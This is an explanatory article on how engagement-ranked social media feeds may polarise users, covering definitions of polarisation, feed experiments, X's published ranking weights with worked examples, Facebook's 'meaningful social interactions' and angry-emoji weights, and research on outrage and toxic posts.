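# How engagement-maximising feeds can polarise their users

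## What engagement ranking is and what counts as polarisation

A social media feed is the scrolling list of posts that users see when they open an app such as Facebook, Instagram, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). There are far more posts than anyone could read, so the company that runs the app has to put them in some order. Most large platforms now use engagement-based ranking, in which a statistical model predicts how likely each user is to react to each post, and the posts with the highest predictions go to the top. Engagement means any reaction the platform can record, such as likes, replies, shares, clicks or time spent on the post.

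Critics have long argued that this way of ordering posts sets political groups against each other. This criticism combines several claims, and the evidence for them is uneven. It is much easier to show that a ranking gives hostile posts extra reach than to show that reading those posts makes people dislike their opponents more, and that the effect lasts longer than a week.

### From newest first to most engaging

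Early feeds were chronological, listing posts from the accounts a user followed with the newest first. By 2010, Facebook was ordering posts with EdgeRank, a formula that engineers set by hand. *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how it worked. A post scored higher if the user had recently interacted with the person who posted it, or if it belonged to a type, such as photos, that the engineers expected to draw people in. Its score fell as it aged, and the feed was still roughly newest first. Machine learning, in which a model extracts patterns from records of past behaviour, soon replaced the hand-made rules. Twitter introduced a ranked feed in 2016, and in 2018 Facebook adopted a metric it called "meaningful social interactions", a weighted total of the reactions its model predicted.

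Platforms had a practical reason to rank posts. Instagram reported that by 2016, just before it began ranking, its users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds.

TikTok, which reached the United States in 2018, went further by drawing its main feed from videos across the whole platform, whether or not the user follows their creators. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, copied the format. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025) that Americans now spend 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time on content from friends. Short videos by strangers have taken over most of the rest. This change matters when reading older research, much of which concerns feeds that consisted mainly of posts from friends and followed accounts.

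The apps are free to use and funded by advertising. Meta (2026) reported that advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or about 98%. The longer people spend on an app, the more adverts it can show them, and the adverts do little to shorten that time. In one Facebook experiment that the court described, users who saw no adverts spent only 7% more time there.

A platform cannot use advertising income to choose the next post, because nobody can trace a month's revenue back to one ranking decision. It can use engagement, because users react to each post, or don't, within seconds of seeing it. Narayanan accordingly describes engagement as a proxy for the company's larger goals. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute calls such feeds "optimized to be good for advertisers first and users second". That may be a little strong, since bored users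 leave and companies do test whether people come back, but the importance of advertisers explains why attention became the target.

### Three things people call polarisation

Affective polarisation is dislike of the opposing political side relative to one's own. For example, a father might agree with his neighbours about taxes and schools but, because of how they vote, still be upset if his daughter married into their family. Researchers usually measure affective polarisation with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then take the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. In the United States that gap averaged 27 points in 1978 and 56 points in 2020.

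Issue polarisation, which many political scientists call ideological polarisation, is the distance between groups' opinions on policy or facts. Two friends who once had no strong views on immigration and now want opposite laws have polarised in this sense, even if they remain friends.

Segregation is the separation of users into groups that see, follow or talk to different people and sources. Two colleagues who follow no accounts in common and read different stories are segregated online, even if they like each other and agree about everything.

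These three often occur together, but they can also occur separately. *Towards global equity in political polarization research* (Falkenberg, Cinelli and colleagues, 2025) cites the Netherlands as a country with wide differences of opinion but little hostility between parties, and Serbia and Montenegro as countries with severe hostility although the main parties are largely moderate. Experiments with feeds have also changed people's opinions and their feelings about the other side separately. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that moving people from a chronological feed to X's ranked one shifted their views on policy and current events in a conservative direction but did not change their affective polarisation. *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) reports that Facebook users who saw more news from outlets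 on the other side grew less negative about the opposing party, while their political opinions did not detectably change.

The X result also shows how easily a shift in opinion can be mistaken for polarisation. If a feed moves everybody to the right by the same amount, the distance between the parties stays the same, so issue polarisation does not change even though opinions have. It rises only if the feed moves people who were already on the right further than it moves the rest. Gauthier and colleagues saw signs of this on one question, about the criminal investigations into Donald Trump, where they judged the effect to be concentrated among his more loyal supporters.

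### Filter bubbles and echo chambers

Writers often use "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" interchangeably to describe segregation, but the first term emphasises selection by algorithms and the second emphasises people's own choices. The activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" and made it the title of a 2011 book. He argued that personalisation removes what a user is unlikely to click, and the user never learns what is missing. "Echo chamber" is an older term, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied to the internet in *Republic.com* (2001). Sunstein argued that people with unlimited choice seek out those who already agree with them and hear their own opinions amplified.

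One way to tell a filter bubble from an echo chamber is to switch off the ranking. The filter bubble should disappear, but the echo chamber should remain because the user still follows the same like-minded accounts. In practice the two are hard to separate, because the ranking takes into account whom people follow and also introduces them to accounts they then choose to follow. Both ideas also have less support in the data than in public debate. Falkenberg and colleagues call the fear that filter bubbles drive users to radical content largely unfounded, citing surveys in 12 developed countries in which most people reported a mainly centrist news diet. Those surveys rely on people's memory of what they read, which is a weak measure, and they do not rule out small groups with very lopsided diets.

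### The loop in outline

A ranked feed is a five-step feedback loop in which the feed shapes users' behaviour and data on that behaviour shapes the next feed.

1. Show: the platform ranks the available posts and puts the top ones in front of a user. Among the football results is a post mocking the other party's voters.
2. React: the user stops, reads the replies and adds an angry one.
3. Record: the platform logs the reply. The log does not contain the reason for it.
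4. Retrain: the company updates its model on these records and those of millions of other people, and the predicted engagement for similar posts goes up.
5. Show again: the next feed has more such posts in it, and the next batch of data comes from that feed.

Division could enter this cycle in three ways. The first is selection. If divisive posts draw more reactions, the ranking will give them more amplification, meaning that people see them more often than they would under a stated baseline, usually a chronological feed. This could happen without anyone's character or opinions changing. The second is posting. Politicians, news outlets and ordinary users can see which of their posts do well, and they may write more of that kind. Once they do, even a chronological feed will be full of hostile material, so the baseline itself will reflect the ranking's influence. The third is a preference shift,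 in which readers come to like or believe different things because of what the feed shows them. A loop can run for years without a preference shift, because the model can keep getting better at predicting tastes the user had from the start.

Feeds that rank by engagement show users more of what they engage with, but the claim that this loop polarises them is a hypothesis. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual version, in which users engage with posts that match their politics and the feed then serves them more of the same. It contrasts this with the idea that feeds polarise people by exposing them to content that is itself polarising, such as contempt for the other party. The first view suggests showing users more posts from the other side as a remedy, while the second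 suggests showing them fewer contemptuous posts.

### Other explanations for rising polarisation

Polarisation has causes that have nothing to do with feeds, and at least four of them are serious competitors.

Voters take cues from party elites, so if those elites move apart or grow nastier, voters may too. Knowable Magazine's *Divided we stand* recounts that in the 1950s the American Political Science Association complained that the two US parties were too alike and ought to become more distinct. The parties later did. Falkenberg and colleagues report a small but significant rise in ideological polarisation among political elites across 21 high-income countries, but no such rise among the mass public worldwide.

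Partisan television may also contribute to polarisation. Limited evidence from the United States and Israel suggests that partisan outlets reinforce the attitudes their audiences already hold. In *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, Broockman and Kalla paid regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN instead. The switch changed what viewers knew and thought, at least on the issues that CNN covered.

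Offline sorting means people increasingly live near, work with and marry those who vote as they do. Falkenberg and colleagues point out that some people may be more isolated from opponents in their daily lives than online, in which case a feed could be where they meet the other side most often.

The last competing explanation is users' own choices. People tend to choose news that suits them whatever the technology, though not exclusively. The Journalist's Resource, summarising Levy's experiment, notes that participants were willing to read articles with opposing views when these appeared in their Facebook feeds.

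Long-run trends help to weigh these accounts against the case for feeds. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva (2025), in *In-Party Love, Out-Party Hate, and Affective Polarization in Twelve Established Democracies*, pooled surveys from 143 elections between 1961 and 2022. They put all the thermometers on a scale from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral, and split affective polarisation into two parts:

in-party love = rating of own party − 5

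out-party hate = 5 − average rating of the other parties, weighted by vote share

Adding love and hate gives the familiar gap between the ratings. Subtracting hate from love shows whether warmth or dislike dominates. A voter who once gave 8 to their own party and 4 to the others, and now gives 7 and 3, has the same gap of 4, but love has dropped from 3 to 2 and hate has doubled from 1 to 2. The balance moved towards dislike in 10 of the 12 countries. Garzia and Ferreira da Silva conclude that citizens in most of the countries may be no more polarised than in the past, but that dislike makes up a larger share of their polarisation. The steep rise in the gap itself is specific to the United States, and earlier research found no parallel elsewhere.

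Feeds cannot by themselves explain a rise in polarisation in the United States, because people in Denmark and Portugal use the same apps. The timing is also evidence against feeds as the main cause. Falkenberg and colleagues trace researchers' turn towards affective polarisation to American evidence from the late 2000s, before machine-learned feeds were common. Defenders of the feed explanation can reply that ranking polarises users where other conditions allow it, for example where two parties face each other and the news is already partisan. Other data conflict with the finding of a rise in one country. SDG Action's *Stopping polarization from destroying democracy* reports that polarisation has been rising globally since 2005, according to V-Dem, a research institute that asks experts to rate countries' politics. The two findings can both be right, because V-Dem's experts judge whether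 a society is splitting into hostile camps, and they cover many countries outside the rich democracies.

### How researchers test a feed

Heavy users of social media differ from light users in age, interest in politics and much else, so comparing the two reveals little about the feed's effect. In a randomised field experiment, researchers avoid this problem by recruiting real users, surveying them and assigning each one a feed at random. Because the groups differ at the start only by chance, a difference at the end that is too large to be explained by chance must come from the feed.

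Gauthier and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's help. They paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological setting for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time. The researchers compared people by the feed they were assigned, whether or not they kept to it, because those who didn't are unlikely to be typical, and dropping them would undo the randomisation. The resulting estimate is probably somewhat smaller than the effect on those who complied.

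Piccardi and colleagues changed only people's exposure to certain political posts on X. Their 1,256 participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the ranked feed before it appeared. A language model scored political posts for hostility to the other party and for antidemocratic attitudes. The extension then moved high-scoring posts down for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their ordinary feeds. The study ran for ten days, with no changes to the feed in the first three, and ended by asking participants to rate their feelings toward the opposing party on a thermometer scale. Roughly three-quarters said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

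Because studies use different scales, researchers often convert effects into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people's scores vary. For comparison, the American thermometer gap grew by 1.08 SD between 1978 and 2020, using the SD from 1978.

An audit measures what the feed displays. Researchers collect posts from volunteers' browsers or from automated accounts and compare them with a baseline. Gauthier and colleagues ran an audit alongside their experiment, using an extension that saved the first 100 posts a participant saw under each setting. An audit shows how much a feed amplifies content, but not whether anyone changed their mind. Outsiders can't measure amplification by reading a platform's code. When Twitter published its ranking code in March 2023, Narayanan noted for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the release left out the trained models and the user data behind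 them, so nobody could run the system to see what it promoted.

Narayanan also points out that experiments can miss harms to a whole society. They rely on the assumption that what happens to one user does not depend on the feed another user gets, but these harms reach both groups in the experiment. If ranked feeds have led politicians and newspapers to be crueller, someone researchers move to a chronological feed for seven weeks still lives among those politicians and reads those newspapers.

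## How a feed scores posts by predicted engagement

Most of what outsiders know about how large feeds work internally comes from X and Facebook. X released part of its code in March 2023 and published a rebuilt version in stages during 2026. Facebook keeps its code private, but in 2021 newspapers obtained a large collection of internal documents in which its staff argued over the ranking. Both companies scored posts in much the same way. A model predicted several reactions to each post, and engineers decided how much each reaction counted.

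### From the whole platform to one screen

X builds its main feed, For You, each time a user requests it. The system gathers candidate posts, predicts how the user would react to each one, combines the predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring posts. It filters posts before and after scoring.

Candidate posts come from two components: Thunder, which fetches recent posts from the accounts a user follows, and Phoenix, which searches the rest of the platform. X (2026) explains in the notes to its code that Phoenix turns the user's past reactions into one list of numbers and every post into another of the same kind. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and selects the posts with the highest totals. In the older system, about half of the posts came from followed accounts, according to X. Messing (2023) pointed out in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open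 Source Algorithm?* that the share depends on the user. Someone who follows few accounts soon runs out of posts from them, and strangers' posts fill the gap, much as they do on TikTok.

The early filters remove duplicates, the user's own posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted. They also remove posts more than 48 hours old, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian description of the August release.

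A second Phoenix model makes the predictions. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a language model from Elon Musk's company xAI that predicts the next word in a text. The adapted model uses a user's history of likes, replies and shares to estimate the probability that the user will like a given post, reply to it, repost it, mute its author, report it and so on. Its predictions for a post do not depend on the other candidates in the batch.

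The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number X's engineers have chosen for that action, and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of an action × predicted probability of that action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative ones. X then multiplies a post's score by 0.75 if the user does not follow its author. When one author has several posts in the batch, X also applies a multiplier that halves with each additional post, to a minimum of 0.25. Finally, X checks the top posts for spam, violence and deleted material before displaying them.

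X's model learns from data how likely a user is to reply to a post, and people no longer choose which facts about the post it uses to make that prediction. X says in its notes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature". But people at X still decide how much a reply counts towards the post's score. In *xAI*, a close reading of the May code, Bessi (2026) found hand-set weights attached to 22 actions.

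Bessi also found that the ranking model receives no information about a post's content. It works from coded identities of users, authors and posts, and from the record of who reacted to what, so a grateful reply and a furious one add the same amount to the score unless a filter catches the post. A separate service called Grox examines the content, including by transcribing the speech in videos, and labels spam and rule violations.

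### What X has paid for each reaction

Social Media Today republished the positive weights from 2023, and PostEverywhere, which sells marketing software, lists the negative ones. *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026) reproduces all the August 2026 weights.

| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
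| Reply that the author then answers | 75 | not listed |
| Copying the post's link | not listed | 20 |
| Tapping "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −74 | −58.8 |
| Blocking the author | −74 | −31.2 |
| Reporting the post | −369 | −234 |

In 2023 a single weight covered "not interested", mutes and blocks, which is why the same figure appears three times.

Doubling every weight would leave the order of the posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter. The like is a convenient unit because its weight was 0.5 in both years. Relative to a like, the weight of a reply shrank from 27 times to 10, and that of a report from 738 times to 468. Starting an argument in the replies therefore raised a post's score less in August 2026 than three years earlier, though a reply still counted ten times as much as a like. X has also begun to favour replies from people the reader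 already follows (Moon, 2026, *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow*).

The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, not the number of people who have already acted. X's developers added a comment to the code on 14 August to clarify this, because many users had concluded from that month's release that one report cancels 468 likes. Antipov relays the developers' explanation that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. On an average post, the possibility of a report therefore lowers the score by less than half as much as the possibility of a like raises it. The weight for a report is large so that such a rare event still affects the score. People also seldom copy a link, which Foreground Digital gives as part of the reason that action earns 20 points.

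The weights also change often. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, compared successive releases and found that the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 by December 2026. He describes this as a heavier penalty, but the weight for a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708 over the same months, so the penalty fell from about 86 likes to about 79.

### A calm post against a provocation

Suppose two posts compete for the top of a user's feed. In the first, a cyclist thanks the council for a new bike lane. The second says that people who vote for the other party are too stupid to be allowed to drive. The probabilities below are invented, and the weights are from August 2026.

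| Reaction | Weight | Calm post: probability | Calm post: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.04 | 0.200 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| Report | −234 | 0 | 0 | 0.0002 | −0.047 |
| Score | | | 0.085 | | 0.178 |

Although the user is more than three times as likely to like the calm post, the provocation scores about twice as high, with nearly all its points coming from replies. It would stay ahead even if it came from a stranger, which would cut its score by a quarter, from 0.178 to 0.134.

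The provocation's lead is easily reversed, though. Without the report term, the lead is 0.14 points, so the calm post wins once the chance of a report passes about 6 in 10,000 (0.14 ÷ 234). It also wins if the user has about a 0.2% chance of tapping "not interested" on the provocation, or about a 0.5% chance of copying the calm post's link to send to a friend. Social Media Today concluded that, for marketers, divisive comments still draw responses but are risky.

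Under the 2023 weights, the provocative post would have scored 0.491, against 0.128 for the other post, before any bonus for replies that the author answered. It would have kept its lead until the chance of a report reached about 0.0012. X's changes since then have halved that threshold for this post.

Each score applies to one viewer. For a user who often reports political abuse, the model might put the chance of a report at 0.001, and the provocation's score would fall just below zero. For someone who enjoys a quarrel and never reports anything, the score would be 0.225. The penalty therefore steers provocations towards people who will argue with them or cheer them on more than it suppresses them. Antipov adds that a report mainly affects what X recommends to people who behave similarly, and that it counts only if the post reached the person through the main feed. This rule protects authors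 against organised campaigns of false reports, but it also means that people outside a post's natural audience can do little to reduce its reach among that audience.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's documents record what happened when a company raised the value of comments on a feed used by billions of people.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour what friends and family shared. He changed his teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have "more meaningful social interactions" (Fortune, 2018). He gave well-being as the reason, since research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than interacting with each other. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

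*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on the leaked documents, describes a second motive for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. Facebook measured the success of the change in points. A like earned one point, a reaction emoji or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. It organised the feed to produce as much of this interaction as possible. Messing quotes a former Facebook data scientist who, when Twitter's formula came out five years later, remarked on how similar it was to Facebook's.

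KVIA reported that the company surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries to find out what they considered meaningful. Respondents said that whom they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction. The points for different types still ranged from 1 to 30.

The change worked as a business measure. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. According to one memo, users found material from close friends more trustworthy and meaningful than material from distant acquaintances. But in repeated Facebook surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse.

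In the autumn Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which drew 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and its articles about animals and self-care did poorly. Peretti had an interest in complaining, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year, but Facebook's data scientists took him seriously. They wrote that the approach had "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", and that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares.

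Political parties told Facebook's researchers much the same. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Parties in Spain said they had learnt that harsh attacks on opponents drew the most engagement. The parties were explaining their own conduct and had a motive to blame the algorithm, but their accounts are still direct evidence that people who wrote political posts believed the ranking rewarded attacks and acted on that belief.

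### The angry reaction

The best-known number in the documents is the weight of the "angry" emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, The Washington Post, 2021) reported that from 2017 Facebook counted each of its five newer emoji reactions, including "angry", as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and suggests a stronger response. Zuckerberg once encouraged users to tap "angry" on posts they disliked, although this made Facebook show them more posts like them.

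In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. Staff proposed giving these reactions less weight, but managers rejected a worldwide change because it would have valued some emotions above others. The company cut the weight of an angry reaction to four likes in 2018, one and a half in 2020 and zero that September, when it also raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

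Some critics thought this story was unfair to Facebook. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* complained that the Post's framing suggested Facebook was promoting anger on purpose, when all the new emoji had the same weight. Wolfe (2021) added that the news media could equally be described as profiting from outrage. The Post's own figures partly support the critics. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times, so at equal weights love contributed about 25 times as many points. But we can learn little about any one kind of post from a total for the whole platform. If angry reactions cluster on political posts, a high weight can greatly raise those posts' scores while hardly affecting the scores of family photos.

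The final cut, which reduced the angry reaction's weight to zero, provides stronger evidence. Facebook had defended the signal for three years, but its data scientists found that after the cut users got less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, with no measurable change in their activity on the site. Facebook altered other weights in the same round, so the cut may not account for all of the reduction.

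Other weights caused trouble too. A live video could count for up to 600 times as much as other posts, and until 2020 a comment containing only a full stop was worth 15 likes. In 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit. The average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. Facebook demoted a bad post by halving its score, which left a post with a billion points still high enough to top the feed.

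### What Facebook said, and what it changed

Facebook said publicly that its 2018 ranking change had achieved the goal it was named for. "Is a ranking change the source of the world's divisions? No," said Andy Stone, a spokesman, adding that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history* (2021) includes a fuller company statement citing research that engaging with friends and family on the platform was better for people's well-being than the alternative. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that Facebook employed a team to catch them.

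Stone's colleagues, the data scientists, had written that the ranking amplified angry voices and gave publishers a reason to be angrier. Stone was answering a stronger charge, that it made readers hate each other. The data scientists had not claimed to show this, and the published memos contain no measurement of it.

People inside Facebook argued about how much engagement to give up. The ranking used "downstream MSI", a prediction of how many comments and shares a post would collect as it spread from user to user. Early tests showed that reducing its role slowed the spread of false content, and in spring 2020 Facebook reduced it for posts about politics and health. Anna Stepanov, who led work on the problem, proposed extending the change to all other posts. She told colleagues that Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff with MSI impact".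 In an internal proposal, Facebook staff argued for the wider change because the software for recognising political posts missed many of them in the countries most at risk of violence. In August 2021 the company announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts. Backstrom said that for such subjects the downsides of relying on engagement now outweighed the benefits.

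### Ranking by time watched

Comments and likes require a user to do something, and most of the time people only look. In a feed of short videos, the length of the look may be the only reaction the platform gets. A platform can rank by that instead, using a prediction of an amount of time where the earlier formula used a probability:

score = weight × predicted seconds of watching + points for other reactions

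The order of posts depends on which measure of engagement the feed predicts. For example, if people watch an 8-second video for 7 seconds on average and a 60-second video for 20, ranking by seconds watched puts the longer video first. Ranking by the share of the video watched puts the shorter one first, with 88% against 33%.

X now combines both kinds of target. Its model predicts whether a user will pause on a post and for how long, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*. The August weights include 0.004 for this dwell time and 0.05 for watching a video properly. The video weight does not apply to clips shorter than ten seconds. In December, Mick found another score for finishing videos longer than 30 seconds, but its weight was still zero.

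Twitter's 2023 formula had apparently left out dwell time, and Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, approved. He argued that ranking by such involuntary signals promotes trashy content that people cannot help staring at, even if they would never choose to share it. But a score based on time gives no extra credit for replies, so a provocative post benefits only if people linger on it. Facebook's 2018 change accepted some loss of viewing time to get more comments, and its staff's complaints about anger followed. In *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin describe an internal presentation from May 2018 titled "Is Ranking Good?" The employee answered "Probably" and remarked that even asking felt "slightly blasphemous".

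### What published code cannot show

X has become more open with each release. *Engagement Weight Calculator* points out that the weights in the 2023 code were placeholders set to zero, which the company could change without publishing anything. Twitter published the real weights in a separate file and revised them almost immediately, which may be why Messing counted a reply as 27 reposts when the figure now in circulation is 13.5. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* noted that readers of the January 2026 release could tell that a block lowered a post's score, but not by how much. In August X added the weights and the code it uses to train its model. In a TechCrunch interview quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, Keith Coleman, a vice president at X, said outsiders could even run the ranker themselves.

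Outsiders can run only a small version of X's model. The one X released in May had two layers, and Bessi calls it a toy, probably at least ten times smaller in every respect than the real one. The August release came with reduced configurations and artificial data. X keeps the full trained model and the records of what users did private, with good reason, since both could expose what individuals read and liked.

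The missing parts matter most for polarisation. In the example of the bike lane and the insult, X has published the weights, 5 and −234, but the probabilities, 0.04 and 0.0002, are invented because only the trained model can supply them. Whether hostile posts have high predicted reply rates depends on how people have behaved, which can't be determined from the code. Narayanan makes the general point that two different algorithms trained on the same data will behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets.

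The size of a multiplier is not enough to predict its effect on a post's audience. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Narayanan explains that the audience could grow by more or less than that, because a higher score brings early reactions, which change later predictions, and the result differs from post to post. Many readers had taken the multiplier to mean two to four times the audience.

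Published code may also contain rules that are not in use. Mick found labels for posts that fish for replies, with a note from X that such posts earn no points for predicted replies. In the example above, that rule would lower the provocation's score from 0.178 to slightly below zero if X's software labelled an insult as fishing. But the final setting that turns the rule on is missing from the public code, so Mick could only guess that it was on. He also found a 70% cut for strangers' posts that attract many reposts relative to likes, which X calls "negativity". X had left that cut switched off.

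Messing saw no sign that the code Twitter released in 2023 was fake, but he thought outsiders would need to audit the system to understand it. He noted that in the same weeks Twitter raised the price to about $500,000 a year for the data that researchers would need.

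## Why hostile and angry posts score well

Ranking models count a furious reply the same as a grateful one, so people who argue with a post are likely to see more like it. In Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, computer scientist Michael Bernstein says platforms misread angry engagement as "a kind of desire for more".

People may engage with a post because they agree with it, object to it or are curious about the reaction. For example, a post might claim that people who vote for the other party are too stupid to drive. A supporter of the author's party likes it, a voter it insults writes an angry reply, and someone with no strong views opens the replies to watch the argument. All three have engaged with the post, though only the supporter agrees with it.

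### Looking, liking and arguing

For *Information Diets Are More Diverse in Attention Than in Engagement* (2026), Barrie, Atalay and ElKattan built a copy of a social media site to measure attention separately from approval. Participants in Britain and the United States had two minutes to scroll through political posts, half from the left and half from the right, in random order. The site cut off each post after about 100 characters, and participants could click "Read more", like the post or share it.

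Participants' politics hardly affected which posts they opened, but they mostly endorsed posts from their own side. For someone one standard deviation further to the right than another participant, the odds of opening a right-wing post rather than a left-wing one were only about 8% higher, while the odds of liking or sharing it were about 90% higher. People may be choosier about what they open on a real platform, where an author's name and picture often make a post's politics obvious.

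The copied site had no reply button, so it could not record objections. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz looked for objections on Facebook by paying to show political posts to more than half a million Americans. ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, a summary of a talk about the research, reports that people engaged more with posts for causes they opposed. Conservatives, for example, were more likely to engage with a post supporting gun control than with one opposing it. Mochon told PsyPost that in some situations users were four times more likely to engage with content they disagreed with.

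Mochon and Schwartz call this the confrontation effect and attribute it to outrage, a mixture of anger and disgust at other people. According to the newsletter of the journal that published their six studies (OBHDP, 2024), outrage and engagement rose when a post made the opposing view seem more threatening or when people thought the topic was important.

The two sets of results seem to conflict, since Barrie and colleagues found that people mostly engaged with their own side. A likely explanation is that Facebook lets people argue, through comments and the angry emoji, and the copied site did not. On a platform with these features, a post attacking Democrats can collect shares from Republicans and replies from Democrats, and a model that counts both may rank it highly for everyone.

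### Moral-emotional words and attacks on opponents

Researchers first noticed the success of hostile posts by counting words. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks* (2017), Brady, Wills and colleagues searched 563,312 tweets about three divisive political issues for words that carry both a moral judgment and an emotion, such as "shameful". Each such word in a tweet was associated with about 20% more retweets, so a tweet with three of them would be expected to get about 73% more than a tweet with none (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73). *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* summarises the theory behind this, which is that moral language signals the author's group and emotion gives readers a motive to share.

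Attempts to replicate the link between moral-emotional words and retweets have produced mixed results, as Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) point out in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. The most awkward result for the original finding came from Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), who built a deliberately absurd model that counted the letters X, Y and Z in each message. It predicted retweets at least as well as counting moral-emotional words did. With hundreds of thousands of messages, almost any feature of the text can appear to matter.

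References to political opponents predicted sharing better than emotional wording did. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) examined 2.7 million posts by American news outlets and members of Congress. Users shared posts about the opposing side about twice as often as posts about the author's own side. Each additional word referring to opponents raised the odds of a share by 67%.

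Hostile posts do not get the most engagement on every subject or at every moment. Among tweets about COVID-19 research, each positive word was associated with 7.5% more retweets, while negative words made no detectable difference, according to *The Asymmetric Influence of Emotion in the Sharing of COVID-19 Science*. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* covers posts by partisan accounts around two events in July 2024, the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the election. Hostility to the other side was usually the best predictor of engagement, but expressions of solidarity became much more predictive immediately after each side's leader came under threat.

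Word counts can show which posts became popular, but not why. Angry authors may have more devoted followers, or the ranking may already have given their posts more reach. Researchers have to change how much hostility people see to find out whether hostility itself raises engagement.

### What happened when researchers hid toxic posts

Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, ran such an experiment in the summer of 2022. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter adverts, to install a browser extension. For two weeks it only recorded what they did. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from about half of the participants, chosen at random, without telling them.

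The software estimated what share of people would call each text toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion, and hid anything above 30%. This removed about 7% of what participants would otherwise have seen and cut the average toxicity of the rest by 73%. The extension worked after each page had loaded, so the platforms had no direct signal that a post was missing.

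| Change after hiding toxic content | Facebook | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent | −9% | no clear change |
| Adverts shown | −27% | −6% (borderline) |
| Opening a post's comments | −24% | −13% |
| Likes, posts and reposts | −10% (borderline) | no clear change |

An index combining all the measures fell by 0.054 SD. This is a small change, though the extension hid only a small part of the feed and did not work on phones. The result is also somewhat fragile, because it became statistically borderline too when the researchers used a more cautious method of calculating the uncertainty. Participants made up for the lost time by spending an extra 1.8 minutes a day on sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit.

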